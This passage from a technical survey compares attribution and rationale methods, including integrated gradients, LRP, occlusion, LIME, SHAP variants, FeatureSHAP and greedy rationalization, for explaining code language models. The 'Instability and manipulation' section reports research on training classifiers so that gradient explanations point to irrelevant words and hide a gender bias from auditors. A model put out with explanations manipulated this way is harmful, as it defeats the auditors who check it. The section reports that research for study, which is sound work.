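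Achtibat and colleagues tested the methods on LLaMA 2-7B as it predicted the next word of Wikipedia articles. They replaced tokens with a neutral value, once starting from the most relevant and once from the least relevant, and measured the gap between the two curves. A larger gap means a better ranking. Input-times-gradient scored 0.18, hardly better than random order at −0.07. Integrated gradients scored 4.05, a combination of gradients with attention rollout 9.79, and AttnLRP 10.93. They acknowledge that the test has the drawback of feeding the model altered text. A different baseline might also have changed the result for integrated gradients.

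The better theoretical properties of integrated gradients didn't always help. In a question-answering test, Achtibat and colleagues checked how often the highest-scoring token lay within the correct answer. For Flan-T5-XL, it did so 10% of the time with integrated gradients, 60% with input-times-gradient and 94% with AttnLRP.

LRP can score the same input differently in two networks that compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this objection against earlier versions of LRP, and the saturation example shows how it applies to the rules above. If min(x, 1) is a single activation function, all the relevance at x = 2 passes to x, which scores 1. The same function can also be written as 1 − ReLU(1 − x). At x = 2 the ReLU outputs 0, so the whole output comes from the constant 1 and x scores 0. Integrated gradients gives x a score of 1 in both cases.

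A second objection, from *Revisiting LRP*, is that existing LRP methods for transformers ignore the positional encoding, which marks each token's position, and so break conservation. This could matter for code such as `copy(a, b)`, where swapping the arguments changes what the program does.

### What counts as an empty program

Integrated gradients explains how a model's output on an input differs from its output on a baseline, so the scores depend on which baseline is chosen. For images, Sundararajan and colleagues use a black picture, which contains no objects and should produce an output near zero. Source code has no obvious equivalent. An empty file is a valid program in some languages, but it can't serve as the baseline because the method needs one with as many positions as the real input.

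Sundararajan and colleagues chose all-zero embeddings as the baseline for text. They admit that these correspond to no valid input, but argue that training tends to leave unimportant words with small embeddings, so a zero embedding represents no importance. However, *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) reported no discernible pattern in its integrated-gradients scores, with the zero baseline as the suspected cause. Pintore and colleagues used a row of padding tokens as the baseline for their vulnerability detectors.

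According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), zero and padding baselines are both out-of-distribution inputs for a next-token model, which never learned to treat them as missing information. A mask token is a better baseline for models trained to fill in masked words, because they learned to treat it as a placeholder for missing text. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) recommends it for the same reason. Many code-completion models predict from left to right and have no mask token, so they lack a clearly suitable baseline.

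A working program can serve as the baseline instead. Gupta, Kanade and Shevade (2019), in *Deep Learning for Bug-Localization in Student Programs*, trained a network to predict whether a student's C program would pass a given test, then used integrated gradients to find the lines behind a predicted failure. All-zero embeddings did not work as a baseline for this task, so they used another student's correct program, choosing the one whose representation in the network was closest to that of the buggy program. A very different correct program would have led the method to attribute part of the failure to harmless differences in style. Their method generally located bugs more accurately than the three existing techniques they compared it with.

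Using a similar program as the baseline also narrows the explanation. The formula multiplies by e_i − b_i, so a token that is the same in both programs always scores zero. For example, if the baseline for the area function is `def area(width, depth): return width *` and `␣depth` is a single token, `␣height` gets all the credit for the change in the output. `␣*` gets none, even if the model could not have made its prediction without it. The scores explain only the difference between the two programs, which is useful when searching for a bug but too narrow for a general account of what the model used.

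A padding baseline has the opposite weakness when a detector classifies a function as safe. If the detector gives the function a 97% probability of being safe and the padding 95%, the attribution scores must add up to the difference, 0.02. Large positive and negative scores may cancel out, or all the scores may be tiny even though the model could have analyzed the function in detail.

### Points that correspond to no program

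Even with a good baseline, the inputs on the path between it and the real input generally don't represent programs. Halfway along, each token's embedding is midway between two others, such as those for padding and `␣height`. Embeddings exist only for tokens in the vocabulary, so this midpoint generally represents no token. The model has never been trained on such inputs, but their gradients count as much as the gradient at the real input.

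*Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021) replaces the straight integration path with one whose points stay close to the embeddings of real words. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) first places evenly spaced points on the straight line, then looks for real words near each one. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* argues that the intermediate sentences may differ in meaning from the original. This problem is worse for code, because a path from padding to `␣*` might pass through `␣+`, which changes the calculation, or a closing bracket, which makes the code impossible to parse.

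*Sequential Integrated Gradients* moves one token at a time from the mask to its real embedding and leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged. This keeps the input much closer to ordinary text but requires a separate path for every token. Because only one token changes along each path, completeness implies that its score, before any rescaling, equals the drop in the output when a mask replaces that token. With enough steps, the method therefore gives the same scores as occlusion with a mask, which needs no gradients.

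### From tokens to identifiers and lines

Programmers think in names and lines, so tools combine the scores of smaller tokens. For an identifier split into `.factor` and `ial`, the usual choice is to add the two scores, although the first also includes the credit for the dot. Pintore and colleagues add up all the token scores in a line, with no correction for its length. Gupta and colleagues average them. Three invented lines show what is at stake:

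| Line | Token scores | Sum | Sum of absolute values | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| B | 0.40, −0.38, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| C | 20 tokens with 0.02 each | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.02 |

Each method ranks a different line first. The plain sum ranks the long line C first, though no token in it stands out, and gives line B a score near zero because strong evidence for and against the prediction cancels out. Summing absolute values puts B first but also adds up noise. Twenty scores that fluctuate around zero roughly cancel in a plain sum, but their absolute values can add up to a large total. Averaging removes the advantage of length, but it can give a long line a low score even when one of its tokens is decisive.

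Only the plain sum preserves completeness, so it is the natural choice for measuring how much of the prediction came from a given line. Another rule may be better for a developer who wants to know where to look first. The choice may make little difference in some settings. Pintore and colleagues got very similar results when they repeated their measurements with absolute values.

Negative scores cause further trouble when a model generates several tokens. A common approach explains each generated token separately and adds up the scores that the prompt tokens receive. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, object that this ignores a prompt token's indirect influence on later output through earlier output. Their method includes this influence by multiplying the scores along each path from prompt to output. It first sets negative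 scores to zero, because repeatedly multiplying signed scores makes them alternate between positive and negative and cancel. This makes the explanation more stable but omits any token that counted against the output.

### Instability and manipulation

Small changes to an input can produce large changes in its gradient. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, searched for slightly altered images that would change an explanation as much as possible. In one case, an image classifier gave a dog's breed a probability of 0.7308 in the original photograph and 0.7307 in the altered one. People could barely tell the photographs apart, but the saliency maps were very different.

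A function can be nearly flat overall and still have steep ripples. Adding 0.001 × sin(10,000x) to a function changes its output by at most 0.001, but can change its slope by as much as 10. Averaging the gradient over nearby points should smooth out such ripples, and SmoothGrad does this using several noisy copies of the input. It still scored −2.22 in Achtibat and colleagues' Wikipedia test, worse than random order.

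For code, the relevant small changes are edits that preserve a program's behaviour, such as renaming a variable. *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (2025) says that token-level saliency often fluctuates under such edits. The explanation is not always at fault, because code models sometimes change their answers when spacing or naming style changes, and a faithful explanation should then change too. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola similarly allow that instability may be acceptable to developers who are debugging a model and want to see everything that influenced it. It is harder to justify in the dog photograph example, where the prediction hardly changed. They also found gradient methods less prone to instability than methods that perturb the input.

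A developer could also deliberately make a model's gradients misleading while barely changing its predictions. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, did this to text classifiers, making their gradients point to irrelevant words. Their altered sentiment classifier gave the same answer as the original on 99% of inputs, but the share of sentences in which the first word had the highest gradient score rose from 8.3% to 99.5%. In another test, they hid a classifier's reliance on gender when it judged whether a biography described a surgeon or a physician. An outside auditor who relied on gradients could miss such a bias.

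The manipulation affected integrated gradients much less. In the same sentiment test, the first word received the highest score in 2.8% of sentences, compared with 2.2% before the manipulation. Completeness helps explain this, since the scores must add up to a real change in the output, and the manipulation hardly changed the outputs. But completeness doesn't determine how that total is divided among the tokens. When Wang and colleagues also trained the original classifier to have small gradients, the figure rose to 47.8%.

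### Why a ranking doesn't say how many tokens are enough

The three highest-scoring tokens in the area function, `␣height`, `␣*` and `␣area`, account for 0.66 of the total of 0.84. A code model's response to one token depends on the others, so the model would not necessarily give "height" a probability of about 0.67 from these three alone, as it would if it simply added up separate contributions.

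Integrated gradients can give a score of zero to an input that is necessary for the output, as an example from Sundararajan and colleagues shows. Let f(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Along the straight path from the baseline to the input, x₁ is the smaller number, so it gets a score of 1 and x₂ gets a score of 0. These scores satisfy completeness because they sum to the change in output. But if x₂ returns to its baseline, the output falls to min(1, 0) = 0, so x₂ is necessary and x₁ is not sufficient by itself.

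Gradient scores have no natural cut-off. Bastings and colleagues measured how far down a ranking a reader must go to find every token that decides the label, which was possible only because they had planted one or two such tokens in each text. For an ordinary prediction, nobody knows the number of deciding tokens in advance, and finding it requires running the model again on smaller inputs. Input reduction, which Wang and colleagues also tested, does this by repeatedly removing the token with the lowest gradient score until the prediction changes.

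## Occlusion, LIME and Shapley values

Input reduction uses gradients to choose which token to remove next, but rerunning the model on the smaller input does not require them. Occlusion scores a token by removing it, rerunning the model and measuring how far the probability of the original prediction falls. LIME and Shapley values extend this idea to combinations of tokens. All three methods work on models whose parameters are private, but their scores depend on the model's output for programs with missing tokens.

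### Removing one token

Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, write the occlusion score of token i for a prediction c as the difference between two probabilities:

```
occlusion(i) = f_c(x) − f_c(x without i)
```

Consider two tokens in the area function, the `␣height` in the parameter list and the `␣width` after `return`. The other eight tokens stay in place. Suppose the model gives "height" these probabilities (again invented):

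| `␣height` present | `␣width` present | Probability of "height" |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.1 |
| yes | no | 0.5 |
| no | yes | 0.1 |
| yes | yes | 0.9 |

Removing `␣height` lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.1, so its score is 0.8. Removing `␣width` lowers it to 0.5, for a score of 0.4. These scores add up to 1.2, although removing both tokens lowers the probability by only 0.8. On its own, `␣height` adds 0.4 and `␣width` adds nothing. The remaining 0.4 appears only when both are present, and occlusion counts it in both scores.

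Occlusion needs one run of the model for each token and one for the full input, usually far fewer runs than building a rationale takes. It also shows which predictions a token counts against. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so an input token's occlusion scores across them add up to 0. Harbecke and Alt propose this zero sum as a requirement for explanation methods, because scores that showed a token supporting every possible prediction would not help anyone understand the model.

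### Broken programs and likelier replacements

The formula does not define "x without i". The simplest choice is to delete the token, which has uneven effects on code. Deleting `␣height` leaves `def area(width,):`, which is valid Python, but deleting `␣width` leaves `return *`, where the asterisk, now directly after `return`, unpacks a list instead of multiplying. The drop from 0.9 to 0.5 may therefore reflect the changed operator more than the missing name.

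Harbecke and Alt describe how deleting words could distort a whole set of scores by making sentences ungrammatical. Suppose a sentiment classifier labels every ungrammatical sentence negative. Deleting a word from "It's a masterpiece" could then flip the label whether or not the word expresses any sentiment, which would make many words look important. In a negative sentence, the same deletions would not change the label. Replacing the word with a placeholder for unknown words has the same drawback.

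Their remedy is to mask the token and let a language model suggest replacements that fit the context. The method, OLM, averages the classifier's output over these suggestions, weighted by their likelihood:

```
f_c(x without i) ≈ Σ_t P_LM(t | rest of x) · f_c(x with t in place of i)
```

Suppose a language model fills the gap after `return` with `␣width` (probability 0.7), `␣height` (0.2) or `␣2` (0.1), and the code model then gives "height" a probability of 0.9, 0.1 or 0.3, respectively. The weighted average is 0.63 + 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.68, so `␣width` scores 0.9 − 0.68 = 0.22, compared with 0.4 under deletion. Much of the difference arises because the language model usually puts back the original token. OLM therefore measures what a token adds beyond its context. Names in code are often easy to predict from their other uses, so a token can score near zero even if the code model relies on it.

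A replacement can also bring in new meaning. Putting `␣height` after `return` makes "width" the natural continuation, so the probability of "height" drops because of the new token rather than the loss of the old one. Harbecke and Alt give an example of the same effect. A classifier correctly labelled the phrase "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending" as negative, and "forced" scored high with OLM but not with deletion or gradient methods. Replacing "forced" with "cold" left the label negative, while "beautiful" and "warm" made the classifier almost certain that the phrase was positive. The high score shows that the word in this position can decide the label, but not that the classifier relied on "forced" in the original phrase.

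Across three language tasks, the average correlation between OLM and deletion scores was highest for judging whether one sentence follows from another (0.60) and lowest for judging whether a sentence is grammatical (0.25). The low correlation for grammar fits the concern about broken inputs, but Harbecke and Alt acknowledge that there is no general test for which scores are right.

Cito, Murali and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Models of Code*, applied masked replacement to classifiers that reviewed code changes at Facebook. Their method looks for a small edit that flips the label. It masks one token, tries a language model's suggested replacements and, if none flips the label, adds another token to the most promising set. The explanation for one warning that a change would slow the software down was that calling `genSimple` instead of `genHandle` would have removed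 the warning. An edit that made the function return `await 5` might also flip the label, but only because the classifier had not been trained on such code.

Cito and colleagues compared replacement with an algorithm that deletes tokens until the label flips, using 11 code changes for which experts had written down their reasons. They preferred explanations that matched these reasons and, among those, the shorter one. Replacement won or tied in 10 cases and deletion in 2. Deletion found no explanation in 4 cases. The comparison is biased towards replacement because they started with 30 changes and dropped those for which replacement found no explanation of five tokens or fewer. Matching the experts' reasons tests whether an explanation is plausible, not whether it is faithful to the model.

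Likely replacements do not always make sense. Some engineers rejected explanations in which the code called a method its class did not have. The search was also slow, taking from 30 seconds for small changes to 10 minutes for very large ones.

### LIME

Removing one token at a time shows nothing about what happens when several are missing. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) tests many random combinations and summarises the results with a simple linear model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure for text:

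1. Make copies of the input with random sets of words removed.
2. Run the model on each copy and record the probability of the original prediction.
3. Give each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original input and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
4. Select at most K words and fit a weighted linear model to the recorded probabilities. Each word's coefficient is its score.

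For the two-token example, the linear model is g = w₀ + w₁ · (`␣height` present) + w₂ · (`␣width` present). If all four inputs are weighted equally, the best fit has w₀ = 0, w₁ = 0.6 and w₂ = 0.2. It predicts 0, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.8, while the true probabilities are 0.1, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.9, so each prediction is off by 0.1. No choice of coefficients can match all four values, because the effect of `␣width` depends on whether `␣height` is present.

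The scores also depend on σ. If the weights are 1 for the full input, 0.5 with one token missing and 0.25 with both missing, the coefficients become 0.67 and 0.27. As the weights concentrate on the inputs closest to the original, the coefficients approach the occlusion scores of 0.8 and 0.4.

Ribeiro and colleagues accept that a linear model may not faithfully explain a strongly non-linear prediction. They suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the sampled copies and reporting this to the user. Even a good fit shows only that the explanation matches the code model's behaviour on damaged inputs, which may differ from its behaviour on working programs.

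LIME can reveal serious flaws in a classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy. LIME's explanation for one post highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are unrelated to either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

This version of LIME records only whether a word is present anywhere in the text. In code, it would treat the parameter `width` and its later use as one feature, and could not show that the order of two arguments mattered. Developers can instead treat each token position as a separate feature, but LIME then needs more samples because it has many more coefficients to estimate.

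Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 samples in a timing test and considered LIME fairly robust to sampling noise because of the weighting. However, *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that fitting the linear model introduces uncertainty that users should not ignore. Small changes to the input can also alter the scores, as Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found for LIME and occlusion on slightly noisy images of handwritten digits.

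### Shapley values

Shapley values avoid occlusion's double counting by averaging over every order in which the tokens could be added. Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Here the players are tokens, and the winnings are the increase in the probability of the prediction. The two-token example has only two possible orders:

| Order of adding | `␣height` adds | `␣width` adds | Total |
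|---|---|---|---|
| `␣height`, then `␣width` | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| `␣width`, then `␣height` | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The scores are therefore 0.6 and 0.2, and they add up to the full increase from 0.1 to 0.9. The 0.4 that appears only when both tokens are present is now split equally between them. For n tokens, the general formula is:

```
φ(i) = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]
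```

S runs over all subsets of the input tokens that do not contain token i, and v(S) is the model's output when only the tokens in S are present. The fraction is the share of orderings of the tokens in which exactly the tokens in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), which applies these values to machine learning models, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). They proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores that meet three conditions, which Sarpong and Commey state as follows:

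- **Local accuracy:** The scores satisfy completeness, as those of integrated gradients do.
- **Missingness:** A feature that has the same value in the input and the baseline scores zero.
- **Consistency:** If a feature contributes at least as much in a second model as in the first, whatever other features are present, its score in the second model is at least as high.

The proof holds only for a fixed v. Sarpong and Commey point out that it does not specify how to compute the model's output when features are missing. Deleting, masking and replacing tokens can give three different sets of Shapley values that all meet the conditions, and the proof does not show which set best explains the model.

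Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the model's output for every subset of tokens. The ten tokens of the area function have 1,024 subsets, and a 200-token program has about 10⁶⁰. SHAP software therefore estimates the values. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) lists several ways to do this, including sampling combinations of features and fitting a weighted linear regression, a method called KernelSHAP.

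KernelSHAP resembles LIME but takes each sample's weight from the Shapley formula instead of the sample's closeness to the original input (Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues, 2023, *SoK*). The regression must match the outputs for the empty and full inputs exactly. In the example, this fixes w₀ at 0.1 and makes the two coefficients add up to 0.8. If w₁ = a and w₂ = 0.8 − a, the errors on the other two inputs are |0.4 − a| and |0.8 − a|. The sum of their squares is smallest at a = 0.6, which gives the Shapley values again.

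According to *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022), the original model-agnostic estimates assume that features are independent. Tokens in code rarely are, because an opening bracket requires a closing one and a variable's use depends on its definition. Sampling subsets as if tokens were independent produces many programs that no programmer would write.

Some methods called SHAP do not remove tokens. Liu, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues (2023), in *On the Reliability and Explainability of Language Models for Program Generation*, used a variant that extends integrated gradients by averaging gradients over randomly chosen baselines. For each generated token, it scores the input tokens and the tokens already generated. When one model generated `setTitle` while revising a Java method, the highest-scoring tokens included `setTitle` and `title` in the original code and `void`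 in the new code. This variant requires access to the model's parameters and has the same baseline problems as other gradient methods.

Occlusion, LIME and SHAP can disagree sharply on the same model. Bhusal and colleagues trained a detector of malicious PDF files on 135 features, such as counts of embedded scripts, and listed the ten most important features according to each method. The LIME and SHAP lists had three features in common, while the occlusion list shared none with either. The features were file statistics rather than source code, so the methods may disagree more or less on code models.

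### Redundant tokens

Occlusion can miss important tokens when code repeats them. Suppose a function contains `height` twice, and the model gives "height" a probability of 0.1 with neither occurrence and 0.9 with either one or both. Removing just one occurrence doesn't change the probability, so both have an occlusion score of 0. Shapley values average each occurrence's contribution over all the orders in which tokens can be added. Whichever occurrence is added first contributes the whole 0.8, and each comes first in half the orders, so each gets 0.4. Harbecke and Alt similarly expect that removing a single word will have little effect on predictions for longer texts.

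Shapley values still give each token a lower score when several tokens carry the same information. If the function contained six interchangeable occurrences, each would score only 0.13, and a less important token scoring 0.2 would rank above them all. Vitale and colleagues warn of the same effect when a function's documentation, signature and body overlap in content.

Grouping the occurrences into one unit solves both problems, since removing them together lowers the probability by 0.8. Cito and colleagues similarly change every occurrence of an identifier at once. They adopted this rule after engineers told them that renaming a class in only one place made no sense. This rule suits classifiers better than next-token models. If every `height` becomes `depth`, a completion model may predict "depth", and the probability of "height" will fall even though the model still uses the parameter in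 the same way.

### When the output is a whole program

A coding assistant's answer is often an entire function, and a closed model may not report any probabilities. *TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) avoids probabilities by generating a new answer for each reduced prompt and comparing it with the original answer. It represents each answer as a TF-IDF vector, which counts words and gives common ones less weight, and computes the cosine similarity of the two vectors. A token gets a high score if removing it leads to a very different answer.

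TokenSHAP tests every prompt that lacks exactly one token, plus a random sample of other combinations. A token's score is the average similarity for the prompts that contain it minus the average for those that don't. This only approximates the Shapley formula, which gives equal total weight to every subset size, whereas TokenSHAP's averages give equal weight to every tested prompt. If TokenSHAP tests only the prompts with one token missing, it ranks the tokens exactly as occlusion does.

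Text similarity is an imperfect measure of changes in a program's behavior. Two functions can behave identically but look different because their variable names differ, while changing `<` to `<=` can introduce a bug and hardly affect the similarity. A high attribution score therefore means that a token influenced the text of the answer, but not necessarily what the program does.

Horovicz and Goldshmidt compared TokenSHAP's estimates with the values computed from all token combinations. Using only the prompts with one token missing gave fairly stable results. Adding about 20% of all combinations, chosen at random, could introduce noise without making the estimates much more accurate. Accuracy clearly improved only when the share reached about 40%. This means generating roughly 400 answers for a ten-token prompt and about 420,000 for a twenty-token prompt, so adding samples is practical only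 for very short prompts.

One test of TokenSHAP inserted random words into prompts and checked whether the method scored them lower than the original words. The average gap was 0.033, compared with 0.017 for randomly assigned scores. Random scores should show no gap on average, so about half of TokenSHAP's gap may have been due to chance.

### FeatureSHAP

Fewer, larger units reduce both the number of combinations and the damage from cutting a program mid-expression. FeatureSHAP, the method of Vitale and colleagues that the introduction mentioned, replaces tokens with "features", such as one requirement in a prompt or one statement in a function. It has three parts:

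- **Splitter:** For a written prompt, GPT-4.1-mini divides the text into meaningful segments without changing any words. For source code, a parser separates the function's declaration from each top-level statement in its body.
- **Modifier:** FeatureSHAP deletes one or more features and gives the rest to the model.
- **Comparator:** For generated code, FeatureSHAP uses CodeBLEU, which compares sequences of tokens, syntax trees and the flow of data between variables. For written summaries of code, it uses BERTScore, which compares the meaning of words in context.

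Vitale and colleagues used similarity measures instead of checking whether the code passes its tests, because the original and new programs may both fail, which would make every feature look irrelevant.

Over ten runs on the same prompt, the splitter produced its most common split 86% of the time on average, but only 20% of the time for the worst prompt, and different splits can produce different scores. Larger units also make the explanation less precise. The area function would have only two features, the declaration and the `return` statement, so FeatureSHAP could not show whether the parameter `height` or the name `area` mattered more. Deleting the declaration would still leave a broken program.

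Vitale and colleagues tested FeatureSHAP on three open Qwen2.5-Coder models, with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters, and on OpenAI's closed GPT-4.1-nano. The models wrote Python functions from descriptions and summarised existing functions. To save computation, the researchers set the sampling ratio to 0, so FeatureSHAP removed only one feature at a time. Although the method is named after Shapley values, the version they tested therefore ranks features as occlusion would.

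In the main test, they inserted an irrelevant sentence into each prompt, such as one about zebras navigating caves. They kept only the cases in which the model's output stayed exactly the same, then measured the share of the total score that went to the irrelevant sentence. These are the average "noise scores" for code generation, where lower is better:

| Model | FeatureSHAP | TokenSHAP | Random scores |
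|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 0.011 | 0.044 | 0.168 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 0.021 | 0.047 | 0.161 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 0.010 | 0.054 | 0.167 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.029 | 0.102 | 0.180 |

FeatureSHAP's median was 0 for every model, but the test almost guarantees this result. Removing the inserted sentence restores the original prompt, and the researchers had already selected cases where both prompts gave the same output. The similarity between the outputs should therefore be 1, the maximum, which gives the sentence the lowest possible score. Averages slightly above 0 may come from rescaling the scores or from runs that gave different outputs for the same prompt. TokenSHAP removes only part of the sentence at a time, and the remaining fragment can affect the output, which may explain its higher noise scores.

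The selection also left out most prompts. Of 1,140 code-generation tasks, 245 remained for the 3B model and 127 for GPT-4.1-nano. The researchers excluded about 13% of the tasks because they had too many features, and most of the other excluded tasks were dropped because the irrelevant sentence changed the output. The test therefore doesn't show how FeatureSHAP scores irrelevant text that affects the model's output.

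A harder version inserted a requirement from a different task. FeatureSHAP's average noise score for the 3B model was 0.009, compared with 0.028 when GPT-5-mini read the prompt and output and assigned the scores. When the explained model was GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-5-mini had the lower average (0.014 versus 0.025), though the difference was not statistically significant. Because GPT-5-mini could identify the odd requirement from its content without testing the explained model, a low noise score is weak evidence of faithfulness.

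FeatureSHAP's savings in time and money are clearer. For code generation, it tested about 7 altered prompts per explanation, compared with about 142 for TokenSHAP. With GPT-4.1-nano, this cut the time from about 51 seconds to 15 and the cost from $0.015 to $0.002.

Vitale and colleagues also surveyed 37 people familiar with AI coding tools, including 18 doctoral students and 7 industry professionals. Each rated six explanations of GPT-4.1-nano's outputs on a five-point scale. The median rating was 4 for both "faithfulness" and usefulness, although one code-generation example received a median of 3 for faithfulness. To rate faithfulness, participants indicated how much they agreed that the most highlighted parts were the most important. They could not see what the model had used, so their answers measure plausibility, as do comparisons of SHAP scores with programmers' eye movements.

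The survey didn't compare FeatureSHAP with any other method, so it can't show whether its explanations were more helpful than simpler ones. Several participants said the highlighting helped them check whether the model had covered their requirements. One worried about mistakenly accepting code that handled the highlighted requirements well but ignored the others.

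## Building a rationale token by token

Attribution scores do not show how many tokens are enough for a prediction. Rationale extraction tests this by searching for a small set of tokens and running the model on that set alone to see whether the prediction stays the same.

### The smallest sufficient subset

Vafa and colleagues write the search as an optimisation problem. If y_t is the token the model predicts from the full context, the best rationale is:

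```
S* = argmin |S|    over all subsets S of the positions 1, …, t − 1
     subject to    argmax_y p(y | y_S) = y_t
```

Here |S| is the number of tokens in S, y_S stands for those tokens, and argmax_y picks the most probable next token. The constraint ensures that the rationale is sufficient, and minimising |S| keeps it short, since otherwise the full context would always qualify.

Checking one subset takes a single run of the model, but a 500-token program has about 2.5 × 10²⁰ subsets of ten tokens or fewer, far too many to check. The problem is also NP-hard, so a method that solved every case quickly would also quickly solve a large class of problems that most computer scientists believe have no fast solution.

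A small example shows why the smallest rationale is hard to find. Suppose a model predicts `height` only if the fragment meets several conditions, such as containing a multiplication, a use of `width` and a sign that `height` exists. Several tokens can meet each condition, and some tokens meet more than one. Finding the smallest set of tokens that meets every condition is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard. Because a neural network can implement such conditions, finding its smallest rationale is at least as hard.

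How hard it is to find the smallest sufficient subset depends on how the model combines its inputs. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) shows that the task is easy for a perceptron, which adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold. Ranking the inputs by importance and keeping the top *k* is enough. Even for decision trees, the problem is NP-complete. The common practice of keeping the top *k* tokens by score as a rationale is therefore sound for models that simply add up evidence, but transformers don't work that way.

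Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, prove that finding the smallest sufficient subset of tokens is NP-complete for neural networks when a fixed baseline fills the missing positions. They also prove that, for an input of n tokens, it is NP-hard even to guarantee a subset within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the minimum size, for any ε > 0. Returning the whole input already guarantees a factor of n, so the hardness result leaves little room for a useful guarantee. These are worst-case results, and ordinary predictions may be much easier to explain.

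### Greedy search

Vafa and colleagues settle for an approximation modelled on a standard method for set cover. Their algorithm, greedy rationalization, works as follows:

1. Start with an empty rationale.
2. Try adding each remaining token in turn, and record the probability the model gives to the original prediction.
3. Keep the token that gave the highest probability.
4. Stop if the original prediction is now the most probable next token. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

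In practice they start with the last token of the context instead of an empty set, because a transformer computes the next token from the vector at that position. For the area function, the search might run like this (with invented figures):

| Rationale so far | Probability of "height" | Most probable next token |
|---|---|---|
| `␣*` | 0.03 | `␣2` (0.12) |
| `␣*`, `␣height` | 0.25 | `␣width` (0.35) |
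| `␣*`, `␣height`, `␣width` | 0.55 | `␣height` (0.55) |

The first round tries nine tokens, and `␣height` raises the probability most. It isn't enough, because after "height *" the model gives "width" a higher probability. The second round tries the other eight. Adding the `␣width` after `return` gives 0.55, and adding the parameter `width` gives, say, 0.45. The search keeps the `␣width` after `return` and stops, after 17 trials in total.

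The introduction listed only `␣height` and `␣width` as the rationale for this prediction. The definition allows that pair, but a search that starts from the last token, here `␣*`, always includes that token in the rationale, so its presence doesn't show whether the model needed it.

Vafa and colleagues also ran an exhaustive search on 50 short English passages to see how close greedy search comes to the shortest possible rationale. The exhaustive search finished for 40 of them, and the greedy rationales for those passages were on average 1.2 times as long as the shortest ones. All 40 had a shortest rationale of six tokens or fewer, so this ratio may not hold for predictions that need more tokens.

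### Predictions from fragments

The optimisation problem refers to p(y | y_S), the probability of a token given only the tokens in S. A next-token model does not compute this directly, because its training covers contexts with nothing missing. In principle, one can fill each gap with every possible token and average the results. For a three-token text with the second token missing:

```
p(y₃ | y₁) = Σ_k f(y₃ | y₁, y₂ = k) · f(y₂ = k | y₁)
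```

Here f is the model's ordinary output. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so one gap requires 50,000 terms and two gaps require 2.5 billion. Giving the model the fragment as it stands and treating f(y₃ | y₁) as the answer takes much less computation. This works only if the model's predictions on fragments agree with its predictions on full contexts, which Vafa and colleagues call compatibility.

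GPT-2 can fail when earlier words are missing from its input. When "the" is the first token of a text, the model predicts a sensible next word. Vafa and colleagues gave it "the" as the only token but changed the position encoding, as if the earlier words had been removed, and the most probable next word became "the" again. In training, a lone token had always come at the start of a text, so the model had not learned what to predict from one at a later position.

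Such errors can distort a rationale. If GPT-2 predicts "court" after "the", a greedy search that starts from "the" must first add tokens until the model stops repeating "the". Some of those tokens may be in the rationale only to prevent that repetition.

The remedy is to train the model on fragments using word dropout, which hides a random subset of the earlier tokens while the model learns to predict the next token from the rest. With enough of this training, the model's predicted probability for each next token should approach the true probability given the fragment.

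If training fragments were chosen uniformly among all subsets of GPT-2's 1,024-token context, 99% of them would have between 464 and 560 tokens, and the probability of one with fewer than ten tokens would be below 10⁻²⁸⁴. Rationales are usually short, so the model would not be trained on the inputs used in the search. Vafa and colleagues instead used the full context half the time. For the other half, they drew a size between one token and the full length, then a random subset of that size.

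They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) for 15 hours on one GPU. After fine-tuning, the model no longer repeated "the", and its predictions on complete texts did not get worse. On a set of templated passages, the average greedy rationale shrank from 13.1 tokens to 7.1.

In natural text, there is no exact answer for what a model should predict from a fragment, so Vafa and colleagues also built an artificial language in which the answer is known. Each string has 17 random binary digits, an equals sign, and then whichever digit appeared more often. They trained one small transformer normally and another with word dropout. Both predicted the final digit equally well when given everything before it.

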